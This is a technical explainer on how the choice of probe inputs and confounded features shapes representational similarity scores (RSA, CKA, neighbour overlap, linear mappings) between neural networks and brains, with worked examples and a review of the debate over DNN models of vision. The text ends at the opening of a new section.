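# How the choice of probe inputs shapes conclusions about a model's internal concepts

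## Comparing a model's internal representations with a trusted reference

Researchers use representational comparison to study which distinctions a neural network makes between its inputs. They present the same stimuli, such as images or sentences, to the network and to a second system whose concepts people already trust, such as a human brain. They then record the internal activity of both and score how closely the two agree. The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to test computer models of the brain, and machine-learning researchers have adopted it to compare networks with one another.

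The stimuli are called probe inputs, and together they form the probe set. The trusted system is called the reference. An input's representation is the pattern of activity it produces at a chosen layer of a network or region of a brain. The researcher sees representations of only the probe inputs, so the choice of inputs limits what the comparison can reveal.

### The procedure

Bossio, Butkus and van den Bosch go through the whole procedure on a small scale in *Tutorial 3*, an exercise from Neuromatch Academy, a training programme in computational neuroscience. They compare AlexNet, an image classifier, with the brains of eight adults.

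1. Choose a reference. The exercise uses the fusiform face area, a patch of visual cortex that responds strongly to faces, and also V1, an early visual area that responds to simple features.
2. Choose probe inputs. The exercise takes 90 photographs from a much larger brain-scanning study. Of these, 45 contain faces and 45 do not.
3. Record representations. Each photograph yields a pattern over voxels, the small volumes of tissue that a scanner measures separately (2,950 of them in one participant's V1), and a pattern over the units of each AlexNet layer (46,656 in the first layer recorded).
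4. Compute a score for each layer against each brain region.
5. Draw a conclusion, for instance about which layer comes closest to the face area.

The second step determines much of the result. Bossio and colleagues expect the face area to separate the 45 face photographs from the rest, and it does. If they had used 90 landscapes instead, that separation could not have appeared.

A trusted reference is a system whose way of sorting inputs someone has independent reasons to accept for a stated purpose. The reasons must be independent because the mathematics of the comparison can't establish which system is the better authority. Human similarity judgements qualify if the aim is a model that groups things as people do. An earlier model may qualify if people have studied it and used it long enough to know how it behaves.

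A reference may be trustworthy for only part of the subject being studied. *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models* (Kriegeskorte, 2009) reviews work in which humans and monkeys saw the same images of objects. The arrangement of the objects in inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, was correlated between the two species. But an exploratory analysis suggested that human cortex distinguishes human faces better, while monkey cortex better distinguishes the faces of monkeys and apes. A model's representation of faces could therefore match that of one species but not the other.

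### Dissimilarity matrices and RSA

A layer has thousands of units and a brain scan has thousands of voxels, but nobody knows which unit should correspond to which voxel, or whether such a correspondence exists. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed comparing the distances between patterns instead of the patterns themselves. If a brain region responds similarly to a cat and a dog but very differently to a truck, one can test whether the model does the same without matching units to voxels. Psychologists had analysed similarity judgements in a similar way since at least 1970, and Laakso and Cottrell had correlated the distance structures of small neural networks in 2000.

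Suppose there are $n$ probe inputs, and input $i$ has representation $x_i$ in the model and $y_i$ in the reference. The dissimilarity matrix of the model is the table

$$D^X_{ij} = d(x_i, x_j),$$

where $d$ is some measure of distance, and $D^Y$ is the same table for the reference. Common choices for $d$ are the ordinary Euclidean distance and the correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two patterns and runs from 0 for perfectly correlated patterns to 2 for perfectly opposed ones. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) then correlates the two tables:

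$$\text{RSA} = \operatorname{corr}\big(v(D^X),\, v(D^Y)\big).$$

Here $v$ lists the $n(n-1)/2$ entries below the diagonal, one for each pair of inputs. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend a rank correlation, arguing that a model can seldom predict more than the order of the dissimilarities in a brain scan. RSA does not measure which units carry a distinction, and using ranks also discards the size of the differences between dissimilarities.

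Three inputs are enough to compute a score by hand. Take an invented reference with one response channel, which responds 0 to a photograph of a cat, 2 to a dog and 9 to a truck. Take an invented model layer with two units, whose patterns for the same photographs are (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4). The Euclidean distances are:

| Pair | Reference distance (rank) | Model distance (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 2 (1) | 3 (1) |
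| dog and truck | 7 (2) | 5 (3) |
| cat and truck | 9 (3) | 4 (2) |

The ranks differ by 0, 1 and 1, so Spearman's rank correlation over the three pairs is $1 - 6(0 + 1 + 1)/(3 \times 8) = 0.5$. The cat and the dog are the closest pair in both systems, but the animal further from the truck is different in each. The result also depends on the choice of correlation. For the same two columns, Pearson's correlation of the raw distances is 0.69 and Kendall's rank correlation is 0.33.

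Suppose a wolf replaces the truck. The reference's response to the wolf is 3, and the model's is (−1, 3). The reference distances are then 2 for cat and dog, 1 for dog and wolf, and 3 for cat and wolf. The model distances for the same pairs are 3, 5 and about 3.2. The score falls from 0.5 to −0.5, although neither system has changed.

### Three other scores

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) entered the study of neural networks with Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Stack the model's representations into a matrix $X$ with one row per input and one column per unit, do the same for the reference in $Y$, and subtract from each column its mean over the probe set. Linear CKA is

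$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T} X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T} X\rVert_F \,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T} Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator measures how strongly the units of one system vary together with the units of the other, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Kornblith and colleagues also rewrite the formula in terms of the principal directions of each system, the directions in which its representations vary most:

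$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j \lambda^X_i \lambda^Y_j \langle u^X_i, u^Y_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda^X_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda^Y_j)^2}}.$$

Each $\lambda$ is proportional to the variance along one direction, and each $u$ gives the inputs' positions along it. If two systems share two directions, and the first direction has ten times the variance of the second in both systems, the first adds a hundred times as much to the numerator. CKA stays the same under rotation and uniform rescaling, and a distinction that produces little variance over the probe set barely affects it, however much the model's behaviour depends on that distinction.

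Kornblith and colleagues supported this weighting with a practical test. They trained ten image networks of identical design from different random starting weights, then looked for each layer's closest match in every other network, which should be the layer at the same depth. CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time and linear regression 45.4%, while none of the older measures based on canonical correlation reached 16%. But in Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, every score they tried did reasonably well. In the image networks, the matching second-to-last layers agreed along only about ten directions, and the photographs came from a collection with ten classes.

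Nearest-neighbour overlap is a more local score. For each input, find the $k$ other probe inputs closest to it in the model and the $k$ closest in the reference, and count how many appear in both lists:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|N^X_k(i) \cap N^Y_k(i)\big|.$$

Huh and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, adopted nearest-neighbour overlap after CKA showed only a very weak trend of alignment between their models, even among models of the same kind of data. They judged CKA's definition of alignment too strict for their purpose. The overlap depends only on the order of distances, and as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes, it ignores exact distances and global geometry, so two systems could agree on every small cluster but arrange the clusters in entirely different ways. The score has to be reported with both $k$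 and the exact formula. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) points out that the overlap rises to 1 as $k$ approaches the size of the probe set, however different the systems are. The formula also changes the score. A variant in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, the survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours in the two lists combined. If two systems share five of ten neighbours, the overlap is 0.5 and the variant gives 0.33.

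A fitted linear mapping asks whether some weighted combination of the model's units can reproduce the reference. With $B$ as the matrix of weights, the score is the share of the reference's variance that the best fit explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_B \lVert Y - XB\rVert_F^2}{\lVert Y\rVert_F^2}.$$

Unlike the other scores it has a direction, and predicting the model from the reference can give a different number. It disregards how prominent a feature is in the model, since a large weight can amplify a direction that barely varies. The freedom to choose weights also makes the score easy to inflate, as the invented example shows:

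| Score | Cat, dog, truck | Cat, dog, wolf |
|---|---|---|
| RSA (Spearman) | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Linear CKA | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, $k = 1$ | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Fitted linear mapping, no held-out inputs | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The perfect scores in the last row are uninformative because, once the means are removed, two weights can fit any three reference values exactly. Kornblith and colleagues proved more generally that when a layer has at least as many units as there are probe inputs, any score that is unchanged by invertible linear transformations of the layer is the same for every full-rank representation. The usual remedy is to fit the weights on some of the data and compute the score on the rest. In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, Schütt and colleagues (2023) test flexible models on both inputs and participants that were not used in the fit.

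### The noise ceiling

A score of 0.4 against a brain may be poor or close to perfect. Scans are noisy and people differ, so even a flawless model of the region would fall short of 1. The noise ceiling is the highest score such a model could reach on the data at hand. Nili and colleagues bracket it between two estimates. Let $d_s$ be the list of dissimilarities from participant $s$ out of $S$, converted to ranks if the score is Spearman's correlation. Let $\bar d$ be the average list over everyone, and $\bar d_{-s}$ the average over everyone except $s$. Then

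$$\text{upper} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} \operatorname{corr}(d_s, \bar d), \qquad \text{lower} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} \operatorname{corr}(d_s, \bar d_{-s}).$$

The upper estimate is too high because the average includes each participant's own noise. An average over a limited number of people only approximates the truth, which makes the lower estimate too low.

A model well below the ceiling leaves something in the reference unexplained. If the best model reaches the ceiling but the ceiling is far below 1, Nili and colleagues advise improving the experiment, since better measurements might reveal faults in the model that noise now hides. The ceiling reflects only the inputs in the probe set, so it does not account for distinctions those inputs do not test. This limit applies even when the reference is an earlier network that always responds identically to the same input, and so has no measurement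 noise and a ceiling of 1.

### Why a score needs its probe set

Klabunde and colleagues define a representation as the matrix that results from passing a fixed set of inputs through a network up to a given layer. For a model $f$, a reference $g$ and a probe set $P$, every score above therefore has the form

$$\text{score} = s\big(f(P),\, g(P)\big).$$

A similarity score between a model and a trusted reference depends on the inputs used to compare them, as well as on the model and the reference. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), for example, fixes a list of evaluation inputs before introducing CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap. These inputs may be pairs, such as an image for one model and its caption for the other.

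Each input's contribution to a similarity score also depends on the other inputs, whereas in an ordinary accuracy test each answer is right or wrong regardless of the other questions. A new input adds a row of distances to the dissimilarity matrix and can change the ranks of the existing distances. It shifts the mean that CKA subtracts from every column, and may turn a minor direction of variance into the dominant one. It can also push an existing neighbour out of an input's list of $k$ nearest neighbours. A statement such as "the model's similarity to human visual cortex is 0.6" is therefore incomplete without the probe set, the layer, the brain region and the measure.

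### Three conclusions of rising strength

The most modest conclusion is simply that this layer and this reference score 0.5 on these 90 photographs. This follows from the arithmetic, within measurement noise.

Researchers can go further and conclude that one model is closer to the reference than another. Nili and colleagues consider such comparisons the minimum for theoretical progress, because showing that a model explains some variance in a brain region is "a very low bar". In their simulation, where they knew the true model, all but one of the candidates correlated significantly with the reference, though several did so only very weakly. The true model ranked first under Kendall's correlation, but under Spearman's, two cruder models that only sorted the images into categories scored significantly higher.

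How widely a ranking can be generalized depends on the statistical test behind it. Schütt and colleagues point out that a test of the difference across participants supports a claim about new participants seeing the same stimuli. To support a claim about new stimuli, researchers have to treat the probe inputs as a random sample from a population. Schütt and colleagues estimate the added uncertainty by resampling the inputs many times with replacement. Because this method only reuses existing inputs, its results generalize only to the population those inputs fairly represent. For example, a ranking based on ninety ordinary photographs provides little evidence about the ranking for cartoons.

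The strongest conclusion is that the model shares the reference's concept. This would require the model to draw the same distinctions as the reference, for the same reasons, on new cases. For example, Bossio and colleagues expect face and non-face photographs to form separate clusters in AlexNet's last layers, as they do in the face area. Those clusters would show that the model draws the same distinction, but the layers might be responding to confounds such as skin tones or close-up framing, which often accompany faces in photographs and would produce the same clusters. A model with the concept of a face should also place a pencil drawing of a face, or a face half in shadow, where the reference places it. The score is direct evidence only about whether the model draws the same distinctions, and only on the probe set. Klabunde and colleagues similarly warn that two models' outputs may agree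 on a set of inputs because those inputs are easy to classify, but differ on unfamiliar ones.

People concerned with AI safety want the strongest conclusion, that the model shares the reference's concepts, because it would let trust in the reference carry over to the model. Suppose that auditors trust human judgement about which requests are dangerous, or trust an earlier model that they have observed for years. They cannot test a new model on every request it will meet. If it shared the reference's concept of a dangerous request, it would represent the same requests as dangerous, including untested ones, so the auditors could rely on what they know of the reference. A description gives them no such assurance, and a ranking may only identify the better of two bad models. Even a shared concept would not guarantee safe behaviour, since Klabunde and colleagues note that similar representations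 can still lead to different outputs. A model may represent a request as dangerous and still comply. Whether agreement on a finite probe set could ever justify the claim of a shared concept is a harder question, and the answer depends on how the tested inputs relate to the untested ones.

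## Separating features that vary together in the inputs

Two systems can respond to entirely different features of the probe inputs and still get a perfect RSA score. In an invented example, each object has one number for its shape and one for its texture. System A responds only to shape, and system B responds only to texture. A researcher tests both on three objects with the (shape, texture) values (0, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 3). Because shape and texture are equal in each object, both systems give the responses 0, 1 and 3. The distances between objects are therefore the same in both systems, and RSA is 1.

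The agreement disappears if the researcher instead tests every combination of two shapes and two textures:

| Pair of objects | Distance in A (shape) | Distance in B (texture) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

Each column has four 1s and two 0s, so its mean is 2/3 and its variance is 2/9. Both entries are 1 in two of the six rows, so the average product is 1/3. The covariance is 1/3 − 4/9 = −1/9, and dividing it by the variance gives a correlation of −0.5. Pearson's and Spearman's correlations are equal here because each column contains only two values.

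One might expect two unrelated systems to score 0. The score is negative because no two objects in the set share both features, so a pair with the same shape must differ in texture. This effect fades in larger sets. Let there be $k$ shapes and $k$ textures, with one object for each combination, and let the distance be 0 for equal values and 1 for different ones. Each object shares its shape with $k-1$ of the other $k^2-1$ objects, a proportion of $1/(k+1)$. The same proportion share its texture, which leaves $(k-1)/(k+1)$ that differ in both. The correlation is then

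$$\text{RSA} = \frac{\frac{k-1}{k+1} - \left(\frac{k}{k+1}\right)^2}{\frac{k}{k+1}\cdot\frac{1}{k+1}} = -\frac{1}{k}.$$

The score is −0.5 for a two-by-two grid and −0.1 for a ten-by-ten grid, and it tends to 0 as the grid grows. Repeating each combination brings the score close to 0 with fewer objects. If a $k$-by-$k$ grid has $m$ objects for each combination, with the same shape and texture but different in some way that neither system registers, the score is $-(k-1)/(k(km-1))$. For two shapes, two textures and five objects per combination, it is about −0.06.

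Shape and texture are confounded in the original three objects because they vary together, so either could produce the result. No calculation on those objects can distinguish system A from system B.

### Confounds planted in photographs

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, tested whether the same thing could happen with real networks, photographs and brains. A background that is always green for dogs and grey for trucks predicts the category. To produce a high RSA score, the backgrounds must also be most alike for the categories that are most alike in shape. Dujmović and colleagues call such a feature a second-order confound. In their example, one system registers only how reflective an object is and the other only its overall shape. The two will agree on a set of glossy balloons, light bulbs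 and dogs, because the balloons resemble the bulbs in both respects and differ from the dogs in both.

The first study compares two systems with known formulas. One computes the similarity of two points in a plane from the straight-line distance between them, and the other from the angle between them as seen from the origin. Dataset A has 100 points in two clusters, centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1). The centres are 9.9 apart, and the angle between them is about 76 degrees, so both systems separate the clusters and their similarity tables correlate strongly. In dataset B the centres are (1, 1) and (8, 8), which are also 9.9 apart but lie in the same direction from the origin. Only the distance-based system separates these clusters, and the correlation is low.

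Dujmović and colleagues use these results to define two effects. A mimic effect occurs when systems that process their inputs differently produce similar dissimilarity matrices, as they do on dataset A. A modulation effect occurs when the score for the same two systems changes with the inputs, as it does between the two datasets.

In the second study, Dujmović and colleagues trained VGG-16, an image classification network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They trained further copies on the same photographs with one added pixel whose position indicated the category. These copies classified perfectly with the pixel and performed near chance without it, so they had learned to rely on the pixel rather than the rest of the image. The network trained on the unaltered photographs performed equally well with and without the pixel.

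The placement of the pixels determined the RSA score. For some copies, an algorithm chose ten pixel positions so that the distances between them correlated above 0.90 with the ordinary network's distances between the ten categories. On photographs with the pixels, these copies scored about as high against the ordinary network as two ordinary networks score against each other. Copies trained with unrelated or reversed placements scored far lower, although they relied on a pixel just as completely. On photographs without pixels, all the copies scored low.

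In the third study, Dujmović and colleagues replaced the ordinary network with a new reference, recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images of objects in eight categories. They added a white patch of five by five pixels to each image and trained networks on the altered images, starting from random weights so that earlier training on photographs could not explain a match. Networks whose patch positions followed the macaques' category distances scored as high as a network trained on a large photograph collection and then on the unaltered images. Networks trained with other patch placements again scored significantly lower. These scores are based on only the 28 distances between the eight category averages, but the pattern was similar with all 3,200 images.

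The fourth study based the confound only on the ordinary hierarchy of categories. This answers a possible objection that the second and third studies fitted the confound to the reference, which would be unlikely to happen by chance in nature. The reference in the fourth study was human inferior temporal cortex, and the 92 test images came from a set that researchers have often used to compare humans, monkeys and networks. The images fall into six categories: human faces, human bodies, animal faces, animal bodies, natural objects and artificial objects. Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels by hand, without consulting the brain data. They put the pixels for the four animate categories closer to one another than to those for the inanimate categories, and the pixels for faces closer to each other than to those for bodies.

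Over five such arrangements, the networks that relied on the pixel matched the brain as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs, with an average score inside the 95% confidence band of the ordinary network's score. Networks with randomly placed pixels scored significantly lower. The brain scans came from an earlier experiment in which people saw the photographs without the added pixels, so the match can only have come from how the pixel positions followed the categories. A network that relies on six pixel positions has little need to distinguish one face from another. Its equal score suggests that much of the ordinary network's score may also depend on the coarse arrangement of the six categories.

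Many features could follow the same hierarchy. Dogs and cats resemble each other more than either resembles an aeroplane, in colour and texture as well as in shape. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that wrongly inferring a shared mechanism from a high score is "not just possible but also probable". Their limitations section is more cautious, and the evidence supports that caution, because the simulations do not show that such confounds are present in existing image sets or drove any published result. To show that, researchers would have to find the features responsible.

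### A confound that nobody planted

One such feature turned up in Brain-Score, a widely used benchmark that ranks image networks by how well they predict brain recordings and behaviour. It uses a fitted linear mapping to predict the brain recordings. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, examined its predictions for macaque inferior temporal cortex, using the same 3,200 images as the third study above. Each image shows an object pasted onto a random background. The benchmark's designers intended the score to measure object recognition, so the background should matter little.

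Malhotra and Bowers fitted the mapping on most of the images and held out 168 pairs, each showing the same object in the same pose on two different backgrounds. They then gave the network either the image the monkey had seen (the control condition) or the same object on the other background (the swap condition). For the four networks tested, the share of neural variance explained fell by more than half after the swap.

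This shows that the benchmark score depends heavily on something other than the object, but the networks and the monkeys may still use the same features. If the monkey's cortex also responds to backgrounds, part of its response reflects the background the monkey saw, and even a perfect model of that cortex would predict the response badly when given a different background. To find out, an experimenter would have to vary the background for both systems and compare how their responses change. Malhotra and Bowers also warn against treating the swapped score as a corrected estimate of object recognition, since the object's texture was the same in both images and could account for the remaining score.

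Switching from RSA to another measure does not remove the problem. *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) describes unpublished work in which the fitted linear mapping predicted macaque activity much better when the images contained the diagnostic patch. The arrangement of the patches made no difference this time, presumably because the mapping does not compare distances. A score near the noise ceiling does not rule out the problem either. *Representation biases* (2025) points out that two people's brains might align strongly while sharing only some features, so a model that predicts a brain as well as another person's brain does could still miss important parts of the computation.

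### Equivalent systems with different matrices

Low similarity scores can also mislead. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that two systems can carry the same information and support the same tasks equally well but have different similarity matrices. Each matrix lists the dot products between a system's patterns for every pair of inputs. These dot products determine the Euclidean distances between the patterns, and the two matrices together determine the value of linear CKA.

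Their simplest example has four neurons that encode a direction on a circle. Each neuron responds most strongly to its own preferred direction, and the preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. The response of neuron $i$ to direction $x$ is

$$h_i(x) = \max\big(0,\ \cos(x-\theta_i)\big), \qquad \theta_i = 90^\circ (i-1) + \varphi,$$

where the offset $\varphi$ turns the whole ring of preferred directions. For offsets from 0 up to 90 degrees, the patterns for the directions 0 and 90 degrees are

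$$h(0^\circ) = (\cos\varphi,\ 0,\ 0,\ \sin\varphi), \qquad h(90^\circ) = (\sin\varphi,\ \cos\varphi,\ 0,\ 0).$$

Only the first neuron responds to both directions, so the dot product is $\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$. When the offset $\varphi$ is 0, the dot product is 0 and each direction activates a single neuron of its own. When $\varphi$ is 45 degrees, the dot product is 0.5 and each direction activates two neurons, one of which they share.

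Another system can recover the original direction exactly from the ring, whatever the offset. It multiplies each neuron's response by an arrow of length 1 in that neuron's preferred direction and adds the four arrows, so its readout weights rotate with the ring. With a 45-degree offset, for example, the direction 0 degrees produces responses of 0.71 from the neurons that prefer 45 and 315 degrees. The upward and downward components of their arrows cancel, leaving an arrow of length 1 at 0 degrees.

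How much the offset changes a comparison depends on the probe inputs. On the directions 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, linear CKA between the ring with no offset and the ring with a 45-degree offset is 0.82. RSA reveals nothing on those four directions. With no offset, all the distances are equal and the correlation is undefined, whereas any two offsets strictly between 0 and 90 degrees give a score of 1. The directions 25, 65 and 115 degrees produce a different result:

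| Pair of directions | Dot product, no offset | Dot product, 45-degree offset |
|---|---|---|
| 25° and 65° | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 65° and 115° | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 25° and 115° | 0.38 | 0.32 |

Turning the ring changes which pair is most similar, and Spearman's correlation between the two sets of distances is 0.5. Someone who saw only this score might conclude that the systems encode direction differently.

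Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove a general version. If a symmetry such as rotation leaves the overall distribution of inputs unchanged, and the task also respects that symmetry, then turning the code and its readout together does not change performance. This remains true when the neurons are noisy, as long as the noise depends on the input only through their responses. It fails for tasks in which particular orientations matter, such as telling a 6 from a 9.

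In larger populations the effect can become very small. When each neuron responds to half the circle and the number of neurons $n$ is a multiple of four, the off-diagonal entry varies over a range of at most

$$\Delta = \frac{2}{n}\tan\frac{\pi}{n},$$

once the patterns are scaled to equal length. This is 0.5 for four neurons, about 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for sixteen. But neurons that respond to narrower ranges keep the effect alive in larger populations, and so can training. In some of the simulations, fifteen neurons settled into four shared preferred directions. In others, a penalty on activity silenced all but four.

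The effect also appeared in networks that learned from images. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small networks to compress and reconstruct 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. Among networks with fifteen active neurons, one entry of the similarity matrix varied with the network's offset (a correlation of 0.76), but the reconstruction error did not (0.03). CKA between two networks fell steadily as the difference between their offsets grew (a correlation of −0.91). The similarity matrices of three standard image models also changed when the images were rotated. This is weaker evidence, because those models learned to recognise mostly upright objects, and treating orientations differently may well help them do that.

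### The dispute over shared mechanisms

Both kinds of error bear on a long-running argument about whether image networks are good models of human vision. Bowers and colleagues started the latest phase with an article that drew more than two dozen published replies. They object to what they call prediction-based experiments, which score a model over a whole collection of images without testing which features produce the score. Even when the original study deliberately varied something, such as whether objects appeared as photographs or line drawings, the Brain-Score benchmark averaged the results over all conditions and so lost the information about how they differed.

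Bowers and colleagues borrow an example from the cognitive scientists Guest and Martin, in which a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock even though the two work in entirely different ways. They conclude that a claim about mechanism needs a controlled experiment, in which the researcher changes one feature and observes whether both systems respond the same way. They appeal to the standard of a severe test, which would very probably expose the claim if it were false. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* applies the argument directly to RSA and calls for experiments that alter images to remove second-order confounds.

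*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a post by the philosopher Deborah Mayo on the blog Error Statistics, describes experiments that separated the parts of an object from their arrangement, two features that vary together in ordinary examples. People and networks learned to classify objects whose category depended on how their parts were arranged, for instance with one part above another. Both did well on the original arrangements. When the experimenters kept the parts but reversed the arrangement, people changed their classification and the networks did not. The networks had apparently learned the parts, which were enough to solve the original task.

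One answer to Bowers and colleagues is that RSA was never meant to identify a mechanism. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers say "similar representations" as shorthand for a similar pattern of distances. They also discuss holism, the philosophical position that a representation gets its content from its relations to the system's other representations. If holism is right, two systems with matching distances represent the inputs alike by definition, whatever features they respond to. Dujmović and colleagues reply that even a holist must deal with the modulation effect, because the distances may match on one probe set and not on another. Holism also leaves out questions that psychologists usually want answered, such as whether vision identifies objects by shape or by reflectance.

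A claim restricted to distances is safe, but it can't support expectations about inputs where shape and texture don't vary together. Researchers have not always kept to this restriction. One study that Dujmović and colleagues quote found that the matrices of networks trained to categorise objects corresponded to those of human visual cortex. It concluded that the demands of categorising objects cause hierarchies of visual representations to emerge in two processing streams of the human brain. This conclusion goes beyond distances to how the brain's representations arise.

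Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) give the most direct defence of large natural image sets in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*. They think researchers don't have to choose between benchmarks and controlled experiments. Natural images are complex and "ecologically relevant", meaning that they resemble what a visual system encounters in life. A controlled experiment answers a specific question, but the experimenter chooses that question based on a theory, and a simplified display may leave out what makes vision difficult. Golan and colleagues concede that large natural sets may give inconclusive results, since nobody designed them to distinguish between mechanisms. They want models that explain both kinds of data, and they regard each failure as a reason to build a better network. For example, after researchers discovered that networks rely too much on texture,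 others developed training methods that made networks rely more on larger-scale structure.

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues reply in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* that this example supports their side, because the discovery came from controlled experiments with complex but unnatural pictures. One picture had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People called it a cat, while networks often classified it by its texture. Bowers and colleagues add that a natural image set is no more neutral than an artificial one, because someone still chose it and its assumptions are just unstated.

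The two sides have moved closer on practice than on interpretation. Li and Mur (2023), in *Neural networks need real-world behavior*, accept the case for controlled experiments and ask that they use more realistic tasks. *Let's move forward* (2023) defends shared public benchmarks and announces new comparisons for Brain-Score, including a controlled study of object shape, according to the critics' reply. Bowers and colleagues welcomed the addition but argued that the benchmark would then have to score how a manipulation changes a model's responses, instead of averaging accuracy over all conditions. In a comment on Mayo's post in January 2026, Bowers credited Brain-Score with a recent competition to build tests that make models fail, but still saw "not much" progress, which he attributed to journals' preference for reports of similarity.

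The critics have the better argument about which feature a system uses. The three objects at the start of this section can't settle that, and neither could more objects of the same kind. Golan and colleagues are right about a different question, because natural images preserve how often features occur together, which a crossed set deliberately removes. If a model will only be given objects whose shape and texture agree, a match based on texture may be good enough. A safety auditor usually can't assume this, because people who want to misuse a model have an incentive to find unusual combinations.

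### Listing, crossing and controlling for features

Researchers can apply these findings before they record any activity. They first list the rival features, which are any features other than the one of interest that could distinguish the inputs. For photographs of objects, the list would include colour, texture, size, position and background. For requests sent to a language model, it might include length, topic and politeness. They then compute a dissimilarity matrix for each feature directly from the inputs and correlate it with the matrix for the feature of interest. In the three-object example, the correlation between the shape and texture matrices is 1, so that set of objects cannot separate the two features.

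The list can cover only features that someone thought of. Photographs have an enormous number of features, and Bowers and colleagues describe earlier work in which networks relied on a single added pixel that people could barely see. Dujmović and colleagues therefore doubt that any statistical method can fully remove unknown confounds from natural images. Splitting the images into training and test halves does not help when the confound is in both.

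The next step is to cross the features, so that each value of one appears with each value of the other. Suppose an auditor's dangerous requests are all rude and the harmless ones all polite. A crossed set would add polite dangerous requests and rude harmless ones, in equal numbers. Full crossing also deals with second-order confounds. The Pearson correlation between the matrix of shape distances and the matrix of texture distances is then negative and approaches 0 as the set grows, regardless of how far apart the individual shapes or textures are. A researcher should compute this baseline for the actual set, since two unrelated systems would score −0.5 on the four crossed objects and about −0.06 on the set of twenty.

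Crossing requires many more inputs as the list of features grows. Four features with three values each have 81 combinations, or 405 inputs with five examples of each. Crossing the two or three features most likely to matter and holding the others constant is often enough, though the result then applies only at those constant values. Existing collections sometimes contain the necessary combinations, as Malhotra and Bowers found with their backgrounds. For text, an experimenter can change one property of a sentence and keep the rest the same.

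Some combinations of features do not exist, and others are so strange that a system may respond to the strangeness itself. A cat with an elephant's skin separates shape from texture, but it is also unlike anything a person or a network has seen before. If the person and the network disagree about it, the researcher should check whether they also disagree on milder conflicts, such as a cat with a dog's fur. Where no natural combination separates the candidate features, researchers can synthesise inputs that do.

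The feature matrices then serve as controls. Besides comparing the model with the reference, the researcher compares each of them with the matrix for every feature on the list. Dujmović and colleagues recommend this use of RSA, in which each matrix stands for a clearly stated hypothesis. On the four crossed objects, three kinds of system would produce these correlations:

| What the system encodes | Correlation with shape matrix | Correlation with texture matrix |
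|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 1 | −0.5 |
| Texture only | −0.5 | 1 |
| Both equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On the original three objects, all six correlations would be 1.

A researcher can also calculate how much of the match between model and reference remains after allowing for one control. If $r_{MR}$ is the correlation between their dissimilarity matrices, and $r_{MC}$ and $r_{RC}$ are their correlations with the control matrix, the partial correlation is

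$$r_{MR\cdot C} = \frac{r_{MR} - r_{MC}\,r_{RC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{MC}^2)(1-r_{RC}^2)}}.$$

Suppose the model and reference matrices correlate at 0.6, and each correlates at 0.7 with the texture matrix. The partial correlation is (0.6 − 0.49)/0.51, or about 0.22, so texture could account for most of the match. If shape and texture vary together perfectly in the chosen inputs, the formula gives 0 divided by 0 and can't separate them. It also removes only what the control matrix captures, so if the researcher measures texture crudely, the remaining 0.22 may still be due to texture. Controlling for texture can also remove too much. When the reference does use shape and shape correlates with texture, it removes part of a genuine match.

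These controls do not solve the problem of equivalent codes. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth show that a published method for subtracting the inputs' own similarity structure cannot in general remove the effect of the offset. A measure unaffected by the symmetry would require knowledge of the whole input space, which researchers seldom have. They can still estimate how large the effect might be by training several copies of a model from different starting weights and comparing them. If copies that perform equally well score only 0.6 against one another, a score of 0.6 against the reference is not evidence that the model works differently. Retraining a large language model is usually too expensive, so researchers can instead test function directly by fitting a readout to each system and checking whether both support the same judgements on new inputs.

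Dujmović and colleagues also ask researchers to write down which differences remain possible despite a high score. For the twenty crossed objects, researchers might write that the model and the reference arrange the objects alike when shape and texture vary independently, and that both matrices follow shape. They might add that every object appeared on a white background, so the experiment did not test whether either system responds to backgrounds.

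## Repeating the comparison on other kinds of input

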